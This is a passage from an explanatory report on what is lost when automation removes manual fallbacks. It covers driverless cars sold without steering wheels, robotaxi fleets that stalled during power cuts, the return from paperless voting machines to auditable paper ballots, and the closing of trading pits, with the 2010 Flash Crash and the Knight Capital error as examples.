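On 10 September NHTSA followed up with a legal order containing 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. Lambert puts the penalty for failing to answer fully and truthfully at up to $139 million. Among other things, NHTSA asked which standards Tesla considers inapplicable to a car with no driver, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls in order to certify the car, which could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. The public version of Tesla's reply is a single sentence claiming the whole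 file as confidential business information. When Rivers reported this on 6 November, NHTSA had not announced a decision.

On the public evidence, Tesla has the weaker case. It would probably argue that rules written for human drivers don't cover a car that can't have one, and NHTSA partly accepted that reasoning in 2016, when it agreed to treat Google's software as a driver. But the brake standard requires a foot control whoever the driver is, and NHTSA wouldn't need to amend it for cars like the Cybercab if it didn't already apply to them. Zoox also needed an exemption from it.

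Whether the Cybercab needs an exemption may not matter for long. When it announced the audit, NHTSA said that the existing standards would stay in force until it finished overhauling them, and that it looked forward to finishing in the coming months. Tesla could then lawfully build Cybercabs without an exemption, and only the earlier cars would remain in question. The agency would have to decide whether to penalise Tesla for selling cars in October that it was allowed to sell the following spring.

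### An owner who can't drive

On 13 November Tesla put the Cybercab on sale to private buyers, by invitation. Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, lists a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and a compulsory "Autonomy Subscription" of $299 a month, with the first month included. Over five years the subscription would add $17,641 to the price of the car. Tesla aimed to deliver the first cars in Austin in December. According to Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, Tesla has described these deliveries as a small pilot to study how ownership works once cars leave its direct control.

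Tesla told buyers by email that the car was available only in supported service areas and needed the subscription to operate. Potter reports in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that those areas are parts of Texas and Florida. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026) adds that Tesla can change them. Muller (2026) sums up the arrangement as "Your car, Tesla's rules" in *Tesla's Cybercab*.

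An owner could lose the service by missing payments or moving house, or because Tesla changes the area it covers, suspends the software after a fault or ends the service. Even if the car were in perfect mechanical order, the owner could only push it a short way, have it towed, or try to sell it to someone in an area where it still works. Owners of ordinary cars are much better off. When the electric-car maker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, its customers worried about spare parts and software updates, but they could still drive their cars.

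This is inconvenient for one household and not yet a problem for anyone else. Rebuild time is short as long as dealers sell ordinary cars and the owner has a licence, because the owner can buy or hire another car. Someone who can't see well enough to drive, as Steve Mahan couldn't, loses nothing with a Cybercab and can make journeys that an ordinary car doesn't allow. This would be different in a town where most households had bought Cybercabs and let their licences lapse, because everyone would then need another car at the same time.

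If Zoox shut down tomorrow, its passengers would book a different taxi, and the company would be left with the useless cars. Selling cars without manual controls to the public moves the risk of being left with a useless car from the company that writes the software to customers who can't change it.

### Two fleets that stopped

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, and the company said they got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But at some junctions the cars stopped and sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go on, and these came in faster than staff could answer them.

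The people who respond are remote assistants, who look through the car's cameras and answer a query from the car or suggest a path. They normally leave the driving to the automated driving system, so one assistant can look after many cars, provided that the cars don't all need help at once.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 assistants, and each request for help takes a minute. On a normal day each car requests help once every two hours. That makes 500 requests an hour, and the assistants can handle 1,200, so they are idle more than half the time. Then a power cut disables the traffic lights, and all 1,000 cars stop and request help at once. The last car waits 50 minutes, and it may have to request help again at the next junction. To cut the longest wait to five minutes, the company would need 200 assistants, ten times as many as it employs and about 24 times as many as it needs on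 a normal day. No company will pay that many people to sit idle. A better solution is software that doesn't need to request help, and Waymo later gave its cars information about power cuts so that they would pause less.

San Francisco's county transportation authority counted more than 1,500 stalled Waymo cars. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, about 4 per cent, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. These cars all had steering wheels, so missing controls did not cause the failure. The wheel was useful to whoever reached a car with permission to drive it, but the city lacked people, authority and time that evening.

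Baidu's robotaxis failed in a similar way in Wuhan, China, where at least 100 of them stopped on 31 March 2026. A fleet shares its software, maps and remote staff, so a single fault can stop many cars at once, which rarely happens with human taxi drivers. Chinese authorities later paused new permits, which stopped the fleets from growing but left existing cars in service. They could do this quickly because each expansion needed their permission. US regulators will have the same option with Zoox until 2028. They would not have it with a car that met permanent standards and needed no permit, though a state could still restrict where it carried passengers.

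### How to move a car that nobody can drive

Zoox's plan for emergency crews relies on its own staff, with a flatbed lorry as the last resort. Under the 2025 demonstration letter, NHTSA required that the cars be able to move out of the way "in either automated or manual mode," even though they have no wheel or pedals. Staff had to be available to go to any car whenever the fleet was running, and to have some means of taking control when they arrived. The agency forbade Zoox from driving cars remotely except for recovery and other short manoeuvres. Zoox calls this exception "Rovebot operation."

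The Zoox does have a manual fallback, although police officers and passengers can't use it. In an ordinary breakdown, the fallback may work as well as a steering wheel, or better, because the person moving the car has practised. It doesn't work if the car can't move under its own power, but a Waymo with a dead motor also needs a tow.

The difference appears when many cars stop at once. If one crew needed 20 minutes to reach and move each of the 63 cars in San Francisco, ten company crews would take just over two hours. If 30 police officers could also help, the job would take about half an hour. A steering wheel lets the many strangers who can drive help move the cars. Waymo loses part of this advantage by requiring a phone call first, when its staff are busiest. In a blackout, a key like Motional's would help a city more than the wheel does on its own.

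NHTSA seems aware of the problem. In July 2026 Morrison told developers to "immediately focus" on what the agency called a clear pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. Carrier Management reports that Zoox then recalled its whole fleet of 105 cars to update the software because the cars might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA granted the exemption later that month, with a requirement to report inappropriate stops on roads. A hundred cars are too few to block a city, but five thousand might if the company put most of them in two or three places and the recovery crews didn't grow with the fleet.

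### The safety record

Supporters of driverless cars can point to Waymo's safety record. A 2025 paper by Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human driver with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, and 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found nine for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers would have caused about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance.

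Waymo supplied the driving data for both studies and had an obvious interest in the result. But the differences are too large for a modest bias to explain, and insurance claims are hard to hide because other people file them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, according to a headline in Carrier Management. The evidence on deaths is weaker. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so even average human drivers would have had fewer than one death over the distance in Kusano's study.

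The record is also mostly Waymo's. NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025, but that total covers many companies and includes crashes that other drivers caused. Crash rates can't be calculated from it without the miles each company drove. Zoox and Tesla have to establish their own safety records. A regulator that let every company remove its controls because of Waymo's results would be trusting software that those results don't cover.

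Nearly all of Waymo's miles were in cars with steering wheels, but nobody was using the wheel, so the cars would presumably have driven just as safely without it. The safety record is therefore good evidence for Google's 2014 decision to stop relying on a driver to take over at speed. It doesn't show whether to keep a wheel for moving stopped cars, because a car avoids the same crashes with or without one.

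Whether a fallback is worth keeping depends on what it costs and the harm it prevents. Suppose a basic wheel and pedals add $1,000 to a car that lasts five years. A company with a fleet of 1,000 cars would pay $200,000 a year for them. If the fleet has one bad day a year, with 63 cars to retrieve, the wheel and pedals have to save about $3,200 per retrieval to justify their cost. A tow costs a few hundred dollars, so the company would do better without them. But the US Department of Transportation values a life saved by a safety measure at about $13 million. On that basis, the wheels are worth having if they save one life every 65 years by allowing the road to be cleared sooner.

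These figures are invented, except for the 63 cars and the value of a life. The answer changes if passengers sometimes grab the wheel, or if a trained crew with a plug-in controller can do the job for less. Still, the figures show why the company and the city might disagree, since the company pays for the wheel and most of the benefit goes to people waiting for ambulances, who may never have taken a robotaxi.

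## What happened when elections gave up paper ballots?

On a paperless voting machine, voters touch their choices on a screen, and when the polls close the machine reports a total from its memory. If a losing candidate doubts the total, officials can reprint it, but they will get the same number whether it is right or wrong.

Paper ballots give officials a record that people can count without trusting any software. The voter has marked each ballot, or at least had a chance to read it. Officials can let machines do the ordinary counting and keep a hand count as their fallback. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, machines count ballots faster, more cheaply and more accurately than people do.

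### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed fault in its software can't change who wins without leaving some way to find out. A scanner with a serious bug meets this definition as long as the paper ballots survive, because a hand count would expose the bug. Even perfect software wouldn't make a paperless machine software-independent, because nobody could confirm that the software was perfect.

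Rivest and Wack call a voting system strongly software-independent if officials can correct a wrong result without holding the election again, and weakly software-independent if they can only detect that something went wrong. The law sometimes determines which kind a system is. Officials can use a paper trail to correct the result if it counts as the official ballot, but only to detect an error if the law treats the electronic record as the vote.

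Rivest and Wack doubted that tests of paperless machines would ever be thorough enough. Defenders of the machines often propose such tests, for example setting a few machines aside on election day and casting known votes on them. Rivest and Wack cite a machine that should have held 10,000 votes but had room for only 3,000. It lost about 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. A test would have caught the fault only if someone had cast more than 3,000 votes. Rivest's (2008) advice in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* was to "verify the election results, not the voting system". He adds that an attacker could write software that counts correctly during a test and miscounts votes at other times.

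Paper ballots don't remove all reliance on software. A blind voter may need software to read the ballot back, and then has to trust that software. Rivest also points out that if polling stations check voters in on tablets that keep no paper record, nobody can independently confirm that the number of ballots matches the number of voters.

### How a sample of ballots tests a result

Officials can check a result without recounting every ballot by running a risk-limiting audit. They draw ballots at random and read them by eye until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will approve a wrong outcome.

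Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 60 per cent to 40, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. In a common method called BRAVO, auditors keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.2 for each ballot for Alice (her reported share divided by one half) and by 0.8 for each ballot for Bob, and they stop when it reaches 20 (1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05). If the first 150 ballots split 90 to 60, the score is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5, and the audit ends. If the two had tied, a typical sample would split 75 to 75 and the score would be about 0.05. If Alice actually tied or lost, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent.

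The size of the electorate hardly matters, so 150 ballots would do for a large town or a whole country. But auditors need many more when the margin is narrow. At 51 per cent to 49, they would need about 15,000, because a margin one-tenth the size takes about 100 times as many. Newer methods reduce the work. *PROVIDENCE* (2022) describes one that Rhode Island's Board of Elections used to audit its 2021 elections.

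*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) treats an audit as reliable only if officials have kept the paper ballots intact, so they need locked storage and a record of who has handled the boxes. A paperless machine leaves auditors no ballots to sample.

### The Netherlands, Ireland and Germany

By 2006 about nine in ten Dutch voters used machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. When Amsterdam also gave up paper that year, the hacker Rop Gonggrijp started a citizens' group called "We don't trust voting computers". The group obtained some of the machines and showed on national television in October 2006 that someone left alone with one could swap its memory chips in about five minutes and make it misreport the votes. A radio receiver several metres away could also pick up some information about how a person voted, because the screen gave off a different signal when it displayed the accented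 letter in the Christian Democratic party's full name.

The government addressed ballot secrecy first. About three weeks before the general election of 22 November 2006, it withdrew approval from a rival machine that leaked stronger signals, and Amsterdam went back to the red pencil. The city had used machines only briefly, and three weeks was enough time to restore paper. In 2007 an official commission recommended machines that would print a ballot for the voter to check, but experts doubted that anyone could build a printer that didn't leak signals too. In May 2008 the government chose pencils and hand counting for the whole country. Municipalities were left with thousands of useless machines and longer nights of counting.

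Ireland bought about 7,500 Nedap voting machines and tried some out in a few constituencies in 2002. The government planned to use them nationwide in June 2004. Weeks before the vote, an independent commission said it could not vouch for their accuracy and secrecy, and the government called off the plan. It then paid to store the machines for years, announced in 2009 that it would scrap them, and sold them to a recycling firm in 2012 for about €70,000. The project had cost about €55 million. Voters outside the trial areas had never stopped using paper, so Ireland still had its fallback when the plan was called off.

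In Germany, about two million people, roughly 4 per cent of those who voted, used Nedap voting machines in the 2005 federal election. Ulrich Wiesner, a physicist, and his father Joachim, a political scientist, challenged the machines' use before the Federal Constitutional Court. On 3 March 2009 the court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge. The machines failed that test, and German voters used paper ballots that September. Towns were left with about 1,800 machines, but most polling stations already used paper and had nothing to change.

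The German test is stricter than software independence. Rivest and Wack would accept voting systems that use cryptography to let people check that officials counted their votes. They argued that voters needn't understand the mathematics, just as people shop online without knowing how encryption works. But shoppers soon learn if a parcel hasn't arrived, and voters have no comparable way to learn that a count was wrong. The losers of an election also have to accept the evidence, and they have reason to distrust a proof that only experts can follow.

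### India's paper slips

India has used electronic machines in every constituency since the 2004 general election. Like the Dutch machines, they kept no paper record. In October 2013 the Supreme Court called a paper trail indispensable to free and fair elections and told the Election Commission to introduce one in stages. The voter now presses a button and sees a printed slip behind a window for seven seconds before it drops into a sealed box. In 2017 the government approved about $490 million for some 1.6 million printers, and every polling station had one for the 2019 general election.

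This restored only part of the fallback, because the machines still produce the count. Officials check the slips from five polling stations in each state assembly seat, or about 2 per cent of all stations. If the slips and the machine disagree, the slips prevail, so officials can correct an error as well as detect one. But the sample stays the same size however close the race is. In a parliamentary constituency with 1,900 polling stations, of which officials check 35, the check would miss tampering with 19 machines about 70 per cent of the time, and that could be enough to decide a close contest. A risk-limiting audit would keep checking slips until the evidence of who won was strong enough.

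In April 2024 India's Supreme Court refused to order either a return to paper ballots or a count of every paper slip printed by the voting machines. Counting close to a million boxes of slips would have been slow, but the court could have raised the sample above 2 per cent in close races. That would have given most of the protection of a full count for a small part of the work.

### How the United States bought paperless machines and replaced them

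In 2000 the US presidential election came down to Florida, where officials held punch cards up to the light and argued over half-punched holes. Congress responded in 2002 with the Help America Vote Act, which phased out punch cards and lever machines and gave states more than $3 billion for elections. Many states bought touchscreens that kept no paper record, which ended the arguments over half-punched cards but left officials no paper ballots to examine. Truthout's *Paper ballots played a key role* quotes figures from Verified Voting, a non-profit that tracks election equipment, showing that machines that record votes electronically, with or without a printer, covered 43.9 per cent of US voting by 2006.

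In a 2006 race for the US House, touchscreens in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice on about 18,000 ballots, and the winner's margin was 369 votes. The most likely cause of the missing votes was a confusing screen layout that led people to overlook the contest, but there was no paper record to show what those voters had meant to do. In 2007 the state's legislature ordered a return to paper ballots, at a cost of about $28 million.

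Many other states waited to return to paper until Russian cyberattacks during the 2016 election made paperless machines a national security issue. Congress then provided $380 million in 2018 and $425 million in 2020, according to the Brennan Center. Researchers measure the return to paper in two main ways. The Brennan Center estimates the share of votes cast on paper. Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term ‘Paper Ballots’* uses Verified Voting's data on where registered voters live and what equipment their county provides.

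| Election | Votes cast with a paper record | Registered voters whose local machines leave a paper record |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 82% | 78% |
| 2020 | 93% | 91% |
| 2024 | about 98% (forecast) | about 98.7% |

The share of votes is higher in the first two rows because people in counties with paperless machines could still vote on paper by post, as many did during the pandemic in 2020.

The apparent step backwards in 2026 is probably due to how voting machines were categorised. Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) expected 96 per cent of voters to have a paper trail, with 69 per cent marking ballots by hand and 27 per cent using ballot-marking devices, and labelled the other 4 per cent paperless. That 4 per cent probably includes voters whose electronic machines print a record for them to check, such as those Ballotpedia's *Voting machines* lists for Alaska, because the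 report has no separate category for these machines. In January 2026, *Trump's promise to require only paper ballots stalls* (Sherman, 2026) found that only Louisiana's machines still lacked a paper trail. Votebeat (2025) adds a handful of mostly rural counties in four other states. Louisiana and a few Texas counties together had 1.3 per cent of registered voters in 2024, so the paperless share is probably below 2 per cent.

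### Georgia's missed deadline

Georgia bought paperless touchscreens for the whole state in 2002. In 2019 a federal court barred the state from continuing to use them, according to Votebeat's *How the Georgia legislature left counties with no way to run*. By then the state was already replacing them with ballot-marking devices, which are touchscreens that print a paper ballot for a scanner to count. The new system cost $107 million. In its first statewide election, the June 2020 primary, voters faced long queues and technical faults. Groves (2026), in *Georgia is shopping for a new voting system for 2028*, notes that many poll workers had trained online because of the pandemic.

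Five months later, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in Georgia by about a quarter of a percentage point. A BRAVO audit of so narrow a margin would have required checking nearly a million ballots, so officials decided to count all five million paper ballots by hand. Counties finished in under a week. They confirmed that Biden had won and found several thousand ballots that were missing from the first count. The Brennan Center points out that Georgia couldn't have done this in 2018.

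Since then, people have argued about which kind of paper to use. Each Georgia ballot shows the voter's choices in plain text beside a QR code, which people can't read, and scanners count the votes from the code. Trump and his supporters falsely blamed the machines for his defeat. Some security experts who rejected that claim had found real weaknesses in the system, though there is no evidence that anyone has used them to change a result.

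#### The code and the text

If a machine printed a QR code that didn't match the text, auditors reading the text would find the mismatch, so by Rivest's test the system is software-independent. A machine that prints the wrong name in both places is a harder problem, because only the voter can tell that the paper is wrong. Rivest (2008) assumed that enough voters would check, and said officials might have to educate them if they didn't.

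In 2020, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether voters would notice errors on their printed ballots. They had 241 people vote on machines altered to print one wrong choice. Without prompting, 40 per cent of the participants looked over their ballots, and about 7 per cent reported the error to a poll worker. At that rate, 10,000 altered ballots would still produce about 700 complaints, enough to raise an alarm. But officials couldn't easily tell whether the machine or the voter had made the mistake, and a recount would only count the same wrong choices again.

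Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem but bring back the older one of voters circling names or making stray marks. In July 2026 Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's chief election official, announced the results of an audit of 1,111,856 ballot images from a runoff (Georgia Secretary of State, *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots*, 2026). The audit confirmed the outcome of all 91 contests and is fair evidence that scanners misread pen marks more often than print. It can't establish whether the machines printed what voters had chosen, because a ballot image doesn't record which name the voter touched. A stray mark usually spoils one vote and remains visible, whereas one software fault could alter thousands, so there is a stronger case for hand marking by voters who can manage it.

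#### Two years' notice

In 2024 Georgia's legislature banned the use of QR codes for the official count from 1 July 2026. It didn't choose or fund a replacement, and it ended its regular session in April 2026 with the matter unresolved. Counties were left with a counting method that would become illegal in three months, four months before the general election. Now Georgia's *Georgia lawmakers race toward July 1 deadline* reports that Victor Anderson, a Republican legislator, had already warned that the only lawful option after 1 July would be to hand-count the ballots of more than six million people.

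Georgia officials improvised, issuing two sets of guidance that ABC News' *Georgia's vote-counting method will soon be banned* (2026) describes as conflicting. AJC's *State election board rejects paper ballots amid looming voting mess* (2026) reports that the State Election Board declined to make hand-marked ballots the main method, to the relief of local officials who feared switching so close to an election. The board later issued emergency instructions for paper ballots in its *Guidance and Authorization for Emergency Paper Ballot Procedures* (2026). For a special election in July, Raffensperger's office planned instead to have scanners count the QR codes on election night, then have other software read the printed text from images of the ballots to produce the official result.

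The governor called a special session, and on 23 June, eight days before the deadline, legislators delayed the ban until 1 January 2028. They also required hand recounts in a few top statewide races if the margin is within half a percentage point, according to ABC News' *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026). Verified Voting's *Voting Equipment News* adds that they expanded risk-limiting audits.

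Georgia failed despite having enough time. The 2024 law gave about two years' notice, and in 2019 and 2020 the state had gone from signing a contract to voting statewide on new machines in less than a year. But nobody had the money or an agreed design to start with. The ban was meant to force a decision, but everyone knew that the legislature could postpone its own deadline more easily than it could agree on a new system.

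Georgia held the November 2026 elections on the old machines, and Verified Voting described election day across the country as orderly. Voters chose Penny Brown Reynolds, a Democrat and former judge, to succeed Raffensperger, and she must certify any new system. Before the vote, she favoured machines because she thought hand-marked ballots were less accurate (Groves, 2026, *Georgia midterms will decide who OKs how people vote*). By the time she won, she had signalled that she was open to either, provided there was a paper record officials could verify (Groves, 2026, *Georgia’s incoming secretary of state takes over a lightning rod role*).

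A committee must recommend a voting system by the end of January 2027. A late amendment allows it to consider only hand-marked ballots, according to WABE's *The 2026 midterms are heating up*. But legislators kept a clause that defines the official vote as text marked and printed by a machine. *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028* (Groves, 2026) quotes a campaigner for hand-marked ballots who believes the clause settles the matter in favour of touchscreens. Anderson replies that the clause covers only how officials count votes.

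The new schedule is tight. If the legislature passes a bill by early April 2027 and buying the equipment takes the four to six months state officials expect, Georgia will sign a contract between August and October. That leaves five to seven months before the presidential primary, usually held in March, to certify the system, deliver it to 159 counties and train the staff. The last changeover took longer and still went badly. Another postponement looks likely unless the state keeps most of its present equipment.

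Georgia may be able to switch to hand-marked ballots at polling stations, since its counties already scan those that arrive by post. They could keep some touchscreens for disabled voters. One Texas county has made this change for $2.3 million, The Texas Tribune reports. It put 1,500 ballot-marking devices into storage and kept about 300 in use for disabled voters.

### Why most places could go back

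In nearly every case, people nearby were still using paper. Most German polling stations had never stopped using it, and Americans in paperless counties could still vote on paper by post. A place that wanted to return to paper could copy its neighbours' ballots, procedures and contracts. Georgia's committee has heard from election officials in Virginia, where most ballots are hand-marked, and in Florida, where a polling station can print the right ballot for each voter in about 30 seconds, according to The Daily Signal's *Georgia Election Committee Discusses Ballot-on-Demand, Needs of Latinos and Disabled*. Voters also needed almost no retraining, because people don't forget how to mark a box.

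Elections also happen months or years apart, so officials can rebuild a voting system while nobody is waiting to vote. But if the touchscreens fail at noon on election day, voters can wait a few hours at most, so a county needs printed ballots and pens already at the polling place.

Courts in Germany, India and Georgia and the cabinet in the Netherlands also had the authority to order the change, and they did so without needing a manufacturer's consent. But an order achieves little without money. The Brennan Center reports that New Jersey required paper for more than a decade while its counties kept using paperless machines, because the state hadn't given them enough money to replace the machines.

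Louisiana shows how long a return to paper can take even when officials want it. It is the last state to use paperless machines statewide. Manufacturers no longer make spare parts for them, so technicians take parts from other machines, according to American Press' *New Louisiana voting machines will cost $100 million* (2026). The state had hoped to buy new machines by the end of 2025. According to News From The States' *Louisiana courts more voting system vendors*, it now plans to use them in some areas in 2027 and needs another two to three years to replace the rest. Political infighting and complaints from bidders have delayed the replacement for years.

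The Dutch could go back to pencil and paper in weeks partly because their voters choose one name from a list. An American ballot may carry dozens of contests, which makes hand counting slow, so American counties usually need scanners as well as paper. Returning to paper therefore means buying equipment, which involves bids, lawsuits and a budget vote. The equipment also keeps ageing after a state has switched. Michigan Public's *Replacing aging U.S. voting equipment will take years and billions of dollars* (2026) puts the cost of upgrading the whole country to the latest federal standard, which requires paper that officials can audit, at about $2.71 billion.

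Buying new equipment cannot restore paper records for elections that have already taken place. When the German court ruled against the machines in 2009, it let the 2005 result stand because nobody had shown that the machines had miscounted, which nobody could have done without ballots to count. For the same reason, nobody will know for certain what 18,000 voters in Sarasota County intended.

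## What happened when markets closed trading floors and manual desks?

Over about thirty years, exchanges moved nearly all their trading from people to computers, and very few have moved any of it back. Unlike election officials, who have months between votes to change how they count, exchanges trade every weekday, and some futures markets run almost round the clock.

On a futures exchange, people trade contracts to buy or sell something, such as corn or a basket of shares, at an agreed price on a later date. Chicago's traders did this by open outcry for 167 years, as Welch, Anderson and Robinson recount in *The Impact of Closing the Futures Trading Pits in Chicago* (2015). They stood in a stepped ring called a pit and shouted prices and quantities, using hand signals when nobody could hear. A farmer's broker phoned an order to a clerk on the floor, who passed it to a trader in the pit, who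 shouted it until somebody accepted. Both sides then wrote the deal on cards, which clerks later compared.

Banks matched buyers and sellers by telephone. A pension fund that wanted to sell 200,000 shares would call a dealer, who named a price and bought the shares with the bank's money, hoping to sell them later for slightly more. The gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices, called the spread, is the dealer's income and a large part of what investors pay to trade.

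An electronic exchange keeps a list of orders and matches them by rule. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes a market that fills the order with the best price first and, among equal prices, the earliest. Suppose Ann offers to sell ten contracts at $101, Ben then offers ten at the same price, and Carl offers ten at $100. Someone who buys fifteen gets Carl's ten and five of Ann's. The computer matches these orders in far less than a second, without needing a dealer to bring buyer and seller together. Most markets still depend on firms that offer to buy and sell all day, but those firms use computers too.

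### How the floors emptied

On 27 October 1986, in a set of reforms known as the Big Bang, the London Stock Exchange let dealers show their prices on screens and trade by telephone. The exchange expected dealers to keep using its trading floor, but the floor was almost deserted within months. People still agreed the trades from their own offices, and computers began matching orders in London's largest shares only in 1997.

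London's futures exchange, LIFFE, kept its pits longer and, as a result, lost nearly all of its trade in German government bond futures, one of its biggest products, to a cheaper electronic exchange in Frankfurt in 1998. Traders want to be where other traders are, so once enough of them had left, the rest had to follow. LIFFE closed its last pits in 2000.

People traded most shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) by hand until October 2006, according to the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The NYSE took about ten seconds to fill a typical small order in early 2005 and less than one second by late 2009.

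Chicago's farm futures also moved from the pits to electronic trading. CME Group, which owns the city's main futures exchanges, introduced electronic trading of these contracts alongside the pits in 2006. In February 2015, CME Group (2015) announced that it would close most of its futures pits. By then, open outcry had fallen to 1 per cent of its futures volume. The last day for most pits was 6 July. The company's New York floor closed at the end of 2016, when it was handling only 7,500 options contracts a day. CME shut its remaining pits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and made most of those closures permanent a year later.

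CBS News' *Traders Silenced* (2015) reports that the 2015 closures eliminated only about 60 jobs at CME. Most people in the pits worked for themselves or for brokers, and most had already left because there was too little business to make a living. CME could have kept the rooms open as a fallback, but it would have had to start paying people to staff them.

People often illustrate the decline of bank trading desks with a fall from 600 traders to two at Goldman Sachs. The figures come from a January 2017 talk at Harvard by R. Martin Chavez, a senior executive at the bank. He said Goldman had 600 people making markets in US stocks in 2000 and now had "two people and a lot of software", according to Harvard SEAS's *An economy of algorithms* (2017).

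MIT Technology Review (2017) adds that 200 computer engineers supported that software. If they worked on nothing else, the desk's total staff had fallen by about two-thirds. But engineers who maintain a trading program can't necessarily price a block of shares over the phone, so the desk had only two people left who could be counted on to trade manually.

### New York runs without its floor

By 2020 the NYSE was the only US stock exchange that still had floor traders working alongside its computers. After people there tested positive for Covid-19, it closed the floor on 23 March and ran fully electronically. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) used the closure to measure what the floor traders had contributed.

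To separate the effect of closing the trading floor from the pandemic's disruption of every market, researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in stocks that lost floor trading with the change in stocks that the closure didn't affect. Suppose the average spread rose from 10 cents to 16 in the first group and from 10 cents to 15 in the second. The design would attribute 5 cents of the first group's rise to the pandemic turmoil and 1 cent to the closure.

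Spreads widened more in the stocks that had lost their floor traders, and prices became less accurate. The University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works, reports that pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 per cent. Brogaard and colleagues compared two partial reopenings, the first on 26 May, and concluded that people meeting face to face pass on information that electronic trading doesn't. Roesch added that clients can give a floor broker some latitude over how to handle an order.

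NYSE's study found that floor traders narrowed spreads most at the market close, when an auction sets the day's official prices, and that this saved investors millions of dollars a day. NYSE has an interest in this finding because the floor sets it apart from its competitors. But NYSE lost little market share while the floor was shut, according to Reuters' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, so customers can't have found the electronic version much worse.

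The design removes shocks that hit both groups equally, but NYSE lists many banks, oil producers and other old industrial companies. If the pandemic hit their shares harder, some of that harm could look like an effect of closing the floor. The reopenings are a useful second check because they came in calmer weeks. Floor traders probably provide a small benefit.

That benefit doesn't show that the floor is a fallback, because the computers were running throughout. Earlier, on 8 July 2015, a software fault had stopped NYSE's trading for more than three and a half hours. The experienced traders on the floor could do nothing because they relied on the same systems. Investors kept trading NYSE's stocks on other electronic exchanges.

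### The crash of 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and in May 2010 each was worth about $50,000. At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May, in an already nervous market, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of them. According to the official account that Kirilenko and colleagues quote, the program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

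Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster, creating a feedback loop. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' orders for fewer than 1,050 were left on the exchange's list, less than 1 per cent of that morning's number.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but no trades took place. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. Individual shares had no such safeguard, and many kept falling. In 20 minutes, people and programs made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

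Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade over four days. The intermediaries, which normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers, never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The fastest of these firms didn't change their behaviour when prices fell. The main problem was that the order was too large for the intermediaries to absorb.

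CME still had a pit for a larger version of the E-mini contract, so people could have done some trading by hand, but the pit normally handled less than a tenth as much business by value. CME Group told regulators that 1.6 million E-minis changed hands in one hour that day, or more than 400 a second. Human dealers might not have kept buying either. In the crash of October 1987, when people still did most of the trading, US shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day and many dealers who traded by phone stopped answering.

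### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its computers mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars of shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it set out to install new code on the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the servers, and nobody checked the installation.

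At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but they didn't normally read these messages and nobody acted. After the market opened, the eighth server started to fill customers' orders over and over.

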